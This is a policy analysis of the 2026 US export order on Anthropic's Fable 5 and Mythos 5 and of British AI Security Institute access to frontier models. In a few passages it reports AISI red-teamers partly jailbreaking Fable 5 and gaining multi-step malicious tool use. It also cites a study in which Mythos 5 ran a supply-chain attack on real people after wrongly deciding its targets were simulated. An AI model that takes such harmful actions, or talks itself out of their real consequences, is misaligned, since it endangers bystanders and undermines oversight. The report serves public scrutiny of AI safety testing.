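The Commerce Department often controls exports by publishing rules that apply to every seller of a product. It can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that certain transactions now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers, and the government does not publish them.

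The letter to Anthropic covered every customer abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main clause, which required a licence to transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also covered "deemed exports", which include releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country, so the order applied to foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices. The Harvard Law Review notes that the legal definition of a foreign person includes people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States.

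Britain's AISI can test a model without holding a copy, by sending questions over the internet to the company's computers and reading the answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated this remote use as a controlled release of the model. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence before AISI could ask the model anything, and allowing access without one would have risked what the letter called "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Without a licence, the testing would have stopped and the British government would have learned nothing more about the model from its own work, although nobody in Washington had forbidden an exchange between institutes or mentioned AISI.

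The order's published wording covers the models but does not mention reports about them. AISI could apparently still use what it had learned before 12 June, and CAISI could still discuss its own findings with British officials, though staff at both may have been more careful while the order was in force.

### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, especially against hacking. Since April, Anthropic had given Mythos models only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it offered the European Union access, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

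The same day, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described on X how he and a colleague had attacked the new model. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes his account. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Three days later, Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one. Both statements can be true, but Davies's makes the safeguards look weaker.

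Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest partners, prompted the order. PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on 12 June that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the president agreed this was a danger. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

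Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reason for the order. The letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described the technique only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

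Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, together with Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists had signed an open letter against the restrictions, arguing that defenders needed the models. Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a second letter that removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Chatham House notes that every organisation on the list was American. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

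| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Position of a foreign government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Selected organisations | Could test with Anthropic's consent |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Needed a US licence |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | Listed US organisations | Needed a US licence |
| From 1 July | Public worldwide | A wider group, with foreign partners to follow | Needed only Anthropic's consent |

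According to a letter that DW reported, Anthropic made three commitments in return. It would search for security risks and fix them, work with Washington on protocols that cover future models as well as Mythos and Fable, and tell the government about malicious activity. To end the controls, Anthropic had also offered the government wider early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

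None of the three commitments mentions allied governments. The commitment on future models probably affects them most, since the US government could use it to influence who sees a new model first. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing.

### What foreign testers lost

Britain had already learned much about both models. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said the government had used the results, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, to advise companies and regulators on their defences. Anthropic said AISI, the US government, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

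The order almost certainly ended AISI's access, though the evidence is indirect. AISI is a foreign organisation under the rules that Lutnick cited, and the letter as quoted made no exception for governments. Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS told The Stack that AISI could not help Anthropic repair its safeguards while the ban lasted. Chatham House also counted foreign safety institutes among those whose access the United States had restricted. When a peer asked for an assurance that AISI could work closely with its American counterparts, the minister did not answer directly, but said that AISI had been able to test both models and that Britain was in touch with Washington.

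If AISI did lose access, it mostly lost the chance to continue its work. In 2025 its staff had retested safeguards after the companies repaired them. In June 2026 they had just partly broken Fable 5's safeguards, and without access they could not check the repairs. The American government said it was worried about jailbreaks, but its order would then have shut out one of the few teams that had shown it could find them.

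The damage was limited because AISI had already done its pre-release tests and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The order also did not apply to other companies, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was released in limited form on 26 June.

The European Union had less to fall back on. It lost its offer of Mythos days after receiving it, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The order can explain only part of that delay, because Lutnick had withdrawn it by the end of June. Nothing public suggests that the institutes of Japan, Canada, Singapore or Kenya had tested either model before release. They lost the same access as other customers, and with it the chance to examine Fable 5 in its first weeks on sale.

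### Britain's request for an exemption

The order did not exempt allies. Anthropic could apply for a licence for a particular user, but there is no public record that it obtained one for a foreign government.

Britain asked for an exemption, and several news organisations reported that the request failed. In the best-known account, an unnamed source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* both relay this account. The New York Post had a separate source. Its report, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), says that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked for a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies, and quotes a Trump administration official who called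 any such exemption "completely illogical". DW later stated that Washington had rejected the request.

There is therefore good evidence that Starmer asked for an exemption and that American officials did not intend to agree. Neither government has published the request or a formal reply. Starmer may have got a softer answer in person at the G7 summit in Évian, which opened on 15 June, but he did not get an exemption.

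The request as reported was also broader than AISI needed. A government worried about leaks could reasonably refuse to exempt millions of British nationals and companies, but a few dozen vetted testers in a government laboratory pose a much smaller risk. There are no reports that Britain asked for an exemption for AISI alone, which might have been harder to dismiss as illogical.

### How other allies reacted, and what Washington replied

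Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days. According to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026), he said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers. At the G7 summit he compared the shutdown with the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions had depended on the same few weak points. Like most allied leaders, he complained about losing a service. The interruption of government testing hardly came up in public outside Britain.

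Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks among G7 leaders and technology executives about making the most advanced models available through "trusted partners". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, attended. Allied representatives had already raised the idea with Lutnick on the first evening of the summit, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Macron's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, took a harder line and said that France could not rely on tools developed by foreign powers.

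The summit produced no agreement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes it as an attempt by European leaders to join a conversation between the White House and one company. The "trusted partners" in Lutnick's letter nine days later were American.

The European Commission was calmer, perhaps because it had an alternative. On 1 July its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and meanwhile had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* also quotes his warning that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation". The warning was a reasonable precaution, since American officials were meeting a delegation from Brussels at the time and disliked the rules that the Commission enforces on AI companies.

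Singapore treated the order as something it had to accept. In a written answer on 7 July, its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier models for the foreseeable future. It thought most users in Singapore did not need the most advanced models, except for research and cybersecurity. The ministry did not discuss testing frontier models for dangers, which also requires access to the most advanced ones, but it said Singapore would keep working with partners on AI safety.

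Washington gave two main reasons for the order. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials told the press that the jailbreak had made this risk urgent. These reasons support keeping Mythos 5 from the general public. They are much weaker reasons for keeping it from a British or Canadian government agency, unless officials doubted that allies could keep an account secure.

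President Trump described the matter as one of competition. He told Axios the problem was that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and he criticised Europe for losing its way in business. He did not say that allies had misused American models.

### CAISI's part

CAISI very probably tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before the order. Transformer reported such a test, which fits Anthropic's statement that the US government helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. None of these accounts comes from CAISI, and the claim of approval comes from the side with the most to gain from it.

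An administration official gave Axios a different account, saying the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Perhaps CAISI's testers were satisfied and officials elsewhere were not. Or the request to pause may have come after the launch, once Jassy had raised the alarm. Either way, the government's technical testers and the officials who decided on the order do not seem to have acted together.

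No published account gives CAISI any role in the decision. The reported chain runs from Amazon to the White House to Lutnick. The evidence Anthropic saw concerned a single technique. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI is inside the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could have consulted it without one, but events moved quickly, leaving little time for new tests.

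Lutnick also cited BIS, not CAISI, when he announced the withdrawal. He said he was acting on a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the two models then presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. BIS might well have asked CAISI's specialists for help with a question about jailbreaks, but neither office said so.

The order therefore appears to have bypassed CAISI, at least at first. That is bad for Britain, because its working relationship is with CAISI. A good exchange between the two institutes could not prevent the order, and it does not seem to have given the British government any warning.

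### The legal doubts

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used that section. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export may end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries.

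The order does not fit the regulation well. The Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation covers specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to foreigners from all countries. The letter also did not explain what military intelligence work the models would make possible. Mayer Brown concedes that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the fear, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented.

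It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who uses software remotely, without receiving the code or underlying technology, has not received an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its sponsors presumably thought that BIS lacked that power. Existing law also defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports had applied to a model's weights, which a foreign user of Fable 5 never receives.

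In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies a technology as subject to control. Kessler's testimony implies that it skipped at least the interagency part. Separately, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

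The legal objections matter to a foreign institute because, if remote use is not an export, AISI can test an American model from London without a US licence, and Washington would need a new law to stop it. But the objections protected nobody in June. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it the same evening rather than risk prosecution while a court considered the matter. Britain had no obvious way to challenge the order, because it bound the company and not AISI. Lutnick withdrew the order without settling the legal questions, so another Commerce Secretary could rely on the same arguments.

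### Whether Washington was aiming at its allies

The order may have been a clumsy attempt to stop Anthropic from releasing the models to anyone. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, suggests it is plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do it. The US government had no general power to order an AI model off the market, and the executive order of 2 June had kept testing voluntary. If officials expected that Anthropic could not enforce a ban on foreign users without closing the service, such a ban was the closest available substitute for that power.

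Several facts fit this explanation, including the failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release. City AM reports that the original aim was to make the company withdraw the models while officials assessed them, and that any reversal would more likely apply worldwide than to particular allies. The 30 June reversal did apply worldwide.

Other observers saw a campaign against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated it a supply chain risk, and Trump told Axios (2026) that he had regarded the company or its chief executive as a threat to national security "a week ago, maybe." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball and a less sympathetic researcher, Peter Girnus, who argued that a company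 that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The partial return of 26 June is harder to reconcile with the idea that allies were only bystanders. By then officials could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and they chose American organisations. A British government laboratory could not use the model, even though a British citizen working for one of those organisations could. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* describes the order as branding allies as adversaries. That is too strong for 12 June, when Americans lost the models too, but by 26 June allies had at least become a lower priority than American companies.

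In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. OpenAI agreed without an export order. Such a request needs no legal basis, and a company can comply without switching anything off, so it is a much easier way for Washington to decide who sees a new model first.

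## The request that British testers wait for US review, September and October 2026

Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. In October a British minister announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models after all.

The episode is the clearest test of whether British access depends on the US government, because little else had changed. No export order was in force, and AISI had the same voluntary arrangements with the companies as before and had tested their previous models.

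### What AISI could test over the summer

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies later agreed to let AISI staff test models before release. Nothing public suggests that the US government is a party to those agreements.

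The export order of June 2026 only briefly interrupted AISI's access to Anthropic's newest models. On 25 July, 25 days after Lutnick withdrew the order, AISI began four days of hacking tests on seven models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI ran 122 attempts, and the companies' filters for dangerous requests were off for these two models.

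In one test, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others would use, against real people who had no part in the exercise. AISI's researchers then re-created the test in simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. CAISI has published no such study, but AISI published this one on 23 October, so any allied government could read about a specific weakness in a named American model.

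AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in early September. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, said so on the record on 9 September.

Press accounts of AISI's earlier access are less reliable. ITPro reported that AISI received Mythos 5 when the model "first launched in April", but the April model was Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, a more powerful version, came out in June on the same day as Fable 5, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The minister who told the House of Lords in June about AISI's early access said only "Mythos", but she mentioned it together with Fable, so she probably meant Mythos 5. The July tests show that AISI had Mythos 5 by then.

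### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations on 1 September. It presented the model as its most advanced for the life sciences and cybersecurity, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Biology and hacking are two of AISI's main subjects.

The Financial Times reported about a week later that AISI had not received the model before its launch. The Next Web, summarising the report, called this a first for a major model. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that AISI had definitely not tested it. Mythos 5.1's version number suggests a small update to a model AISI already knew well, but AISI could not tell how small the change was without testing the new version.

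Some UK government officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, though they had no confirmation. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The best clue is Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", so it was evidently not deciding alone who could have the model.

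Anthropic was still dealing with foreign governments. In early September it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and kept only its newest model, Mythos 5.1, in the United States. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test Astra before release. Perhaps US agencies had finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI after its experience with the export order.

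AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He was probably replying to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of 7 September in which Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained that the committee had waited almost two months for AISI to respond to its request for a meeting. Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and did not mention Mythos 5.1. He asked for a response by 15 September.

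De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This presented the decision as a restriction on all foreign organisations rather than a snub to AISI. He added that AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily. Mint quotes his claim that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He gave Astra as an example. The phrase "a range of models" was careful, because AISI could miss one without contradicting him.

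The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was less informative when asked in the Commons on 9 September about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model. He replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office then headed by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait for US review. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies refused to comment, Stan notes, and the White House did not answer either news organisation.

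There is little reason to doubt that the White House made the request, since it has been confirmed in both the US and Britain. But it is unclear when the White House did so, whether it put anything in writing, and how long it expected AISI to wait.

If the request came after 1 September, it could not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British officials at its launch. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request led Anthropic to stop them from reviewing the model, but the evidence supports only Mint's weaker claim that Anthropic "appears to have followed" the request. There is no comparable evidence about OpenAI, which had given AISI its most powerful model only weeks earlier.

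The request may also have covered models that the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If he is right, AISI lost less than it did with Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. Assuming the companies sold the new models in Britain as usual, AISI's staff could use them from the first day, like any customer. They would still have lost the chance to test the models before release, and probably access to versions with reduced safeguards.

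The table lists the main models and the basis for what is known about each. All dates are in 2026.

| Model | Release | Who could test it, and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April, to selected organisations | AISI, which published results in the spring | On the record: AISI |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June; Mythos 5 only to selected organisations | AISI before release; AISI tested Mythos 5 again on 25–28 July | On the record: a minister and AISI |
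| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June | AISI, on 25–28 July | On the record: AISI |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to US organisations | US organisations from launch; no confirmed AISI test by early December | On the record: Anthropic and de Zoete |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | AISI before release | On the record: Cabinet Office and de Zoete |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly US agencies first; no confirmed date for AISI | Unnamed officials |
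| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Restricted to vetted security experts at first | AISI, by 12 October | On the record: Narayan, the AI minister |

### Washington's reason and London's worry

The senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Project Glasswing followed the same reasoning by giving defenders time to repair their software first. An official also gave this reason in June when defending the export order.

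AISI's accident in July, when a British test led an American model to attack outsiders, gives the American argument some support. Mint suggests that recent cases of models hacking into external systems may explain the request. However, no official is reported to have cited AISI's accident, and American companies lost control of their own tests in the same period. The accidents are a good reason for both countries to contain tests better, but they do not show that American testers should go first.

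The official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that prior review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The companies' nationality explains why Washington can make such a request, but not why a test by AISI would be dangerous.

The claim about a settled policy is harder to judge. AISI had Fable 5 before its release in June and Astra before its release in September, which seems to contradict the claim but would fit it if US agencies had finished their own tests before the companies passed the models on. In that case, British testers may have been waiting behind US agencies for some time, and the wait became long enough to notice in September. Any such policy cannot go back very far, however, because the US and British institutes tested Claude and o1 during the same weeks in 2024.

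British officials feared that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 was the start of a trend and that AISI would stop receiving the most advanced models. According to Minval Politika, they worried about national security and about economic damage if Britain fell behind in access. In August, before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear that only Washington would review frontier models.

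Britain also has systems to secure, and in June it used AISI's early results to do so. If AISI has to wait until American systems are safe, British systems may still be unprotected when a model goes on sale. The American argument for going first is therefore also a good argument for giving AISI the model early, unless officials believe British testers would leak it.

### CAISI and the length of the wait

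The request reportedly came from the White House, and none of the reports says that CAISI proposed or supported it. CAISI's June 2025 mandate does not require Americans to test first, and the cyber director's office did not need CAISI's authority to make requests of the companies.

CAISI may still have affected how long AISI waited. When US review comes first, foreign testers have to wait for the agency that does it, and CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already receives models before release. The unpublished August framework may settle who reviews what. Semafor reports that prominent organisations on the left and right have jointly asked for its release.

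If CAISI carried out the reviews, its small budget could have lengthened the wait, especially because two companies launched three models on 22 September.

Testing is a less convincing explanation for the delay over Mythos 5.1. American organisations had the model from 1 September, so US officials had presumably seen enough of it by then to accept its release. AISI still did not have it when de Zoete wrote his letter. If the official's account is right, what remained was securing American systems, which is mostly a job for the agencies that run them. Alternatively, the White House may simply have wanted to keep the model in the US for a while, with no specific repairs to finish first.

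Testing in a fixed order disadvantages the Americans too. CAISI can send its findings to AISI under the 2024 memorandum, but AISI cannot check them without access to the model. AISI's staff also cannot look for weaknesses in the weeks before release, when a company can fix them before customers are exposed. This is a considerable loss because AISI has a record of finding such weaknesses.

### The reversal

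The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, which Politico had revealed 17 days earlier. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary, American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

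Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in London the next day that AISI was conducting "rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He also said that the British government had been working with the US government and the companies for several weeks "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September.

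Narayan chose the word "retain", although the press described a reversal. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The wording let Narayan announce a success without accusing Washington of taking anything away. His speech is therefore clearer evidence of the outcome than of the earlier ban.

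The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had said it would limit Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, so AISI had a model that the British public could not use. But this does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic had given AISI anything. The day after the speech, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* stated that AISI was again receiving major American models before release, but it did not name any from OpenAI or Anthropic.

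The Telegraph credited the change to Narayan's lobbying. Reports of the reversal do not mention CAISI or the memorandum between the institutes. Britain apparently got its access back through ministers, company executives and a king, which suggests that CAISI and AISI could not have settled the matter between themselves. A smaller ally might struggle to get similar help.

When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

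His caution was sensible, because neither government has published any terms and the White House withdrew its request informally, so it can repeat it. Jay Clayton, who replaced Cairncross in November, may see no reason to change the arrangement, but no public commitment requires him to keep it.

The two governments also disagree about regulation. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree global principles for frontier AI. LBC noted that this could cause further friction with Trump, who has said he would resist attempts to restrain the technology. If the disagreement became serious, Washington could easily withdraw AISI's access.

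The companies also have good reason to do what Washington asks, as both did in June, because they could lose foreign customers if they refuse. Their agreements with AISI are voluntary, so they would break no publicly known contract by refusing Britain.

The reversal helped only Britain, as far as anyone has reported, because Canada, Japan and the other members of the Network had no known access to unreleased American models that Washington could restore.

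### What AISI has tested since October

By early December, neither AISI nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed a British test of Mythos 5.1. AISI's October study was about Mythos 5's behaviour in the July tests. There is also no public confirmation that AISI tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna after Narayan's speech.

The latest evidence of continued cooperation is a letter from Anthropic, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). In it, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, told Byrne's committee on 4 December that the company valued its work with AISI "on the safety and security of our models" and looked forward to continuing it. White did not say which models, so the letter does not show whether AISI was testing Mythos 5.1 or still working only on older models.

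AISI was still advising the government about frontier AI. In a letter to Burnham, made public on 30 November, it warned that AI systems could soon improve themselves without human involvement, a prospect that "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI may have based these judgements partly on its own tests of new models, but it could also have reached them from published research and conversations with the companies, so the letter is weak evidence about whether it had access to new models.

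AISI may have tested Mythos 5.1 without announcing it. It does not publish everything it finds; for example, it left biology results from 2024 unpublished. British ministers would presumably know about such a test, but other allies would have no way to tell.

Anthropic could also withhold information on its own authority. Byrne had asked the company about passages it had removed from a report by METR, an independent organisation that had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White refused to give the committee the full version, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She accepted that this made the findings harder for others to verify. Her letter does not mention any American restriction.

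## What allies have done to depend less on Washington

Most allied governments never had early access to American models, so they had none to regain when the White House dropped its objection to British testing in October 2026. They have sought information about the models from what Britain publishes, from agreements with one another and with the companies, and through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They learn more this way than they now do from CAISI, but most of the information still depends on an American company agreeing to show someone its model.

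### What AISI publishes

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Marta Granados Hernández, a policy fellow at the think tank CEPA, writes that AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

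Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack strings dozens of steps together, so AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 16. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60%, so the average number of steps is probably the more reliable measure.

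AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker with more money could expect to get further. AISI concluded, as it later did about Kimi K3, that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not tell how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves systems that control physical equipment. It got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems.

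AISI ended by advising defenders to install security updates, control who can log in, and keep full logs. Officials in Ottawa or Canberra could read all this while Mythos Preview was still closed to the public. CAISI published its first score for the model three months later, in a report on a Chinese competitor.

AISI also repeats its tests, which lets outsiders follow the trend. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster estimate, though AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A newer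 version of Mythos also cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, presumably including Cooling Tower. A trend is more useful than a single score to a ministry deciding how fast to replace old computer systems.

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is broader, covering hacking as well as models' help with biology and chemistry, their autonomous behaviour, their safeguards and their influence on people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as AISI's first public overview, based on two years of testing. CAISI has published no such overview of American models. According to the factsheet, AISI's findings also feed into its dealings with unnamed "international counterparts", so some governments probably learn more from the UK than the public does.

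Granados Hernández concludes that London is the best place for an independent review when the next AI scare comes. She points out that the UK's AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, releases its testing software openly and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Her fellowship is named after Google, which is a reason for some caution, but these facts support her conclusion. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told her he doubted that any single evaluator could set standards for the world.

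### The agreement between Britain and Australia

On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share research findings and information on what frontier models can do, including in cyberattacks, and will work together on good testing practice. The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support for the Network.

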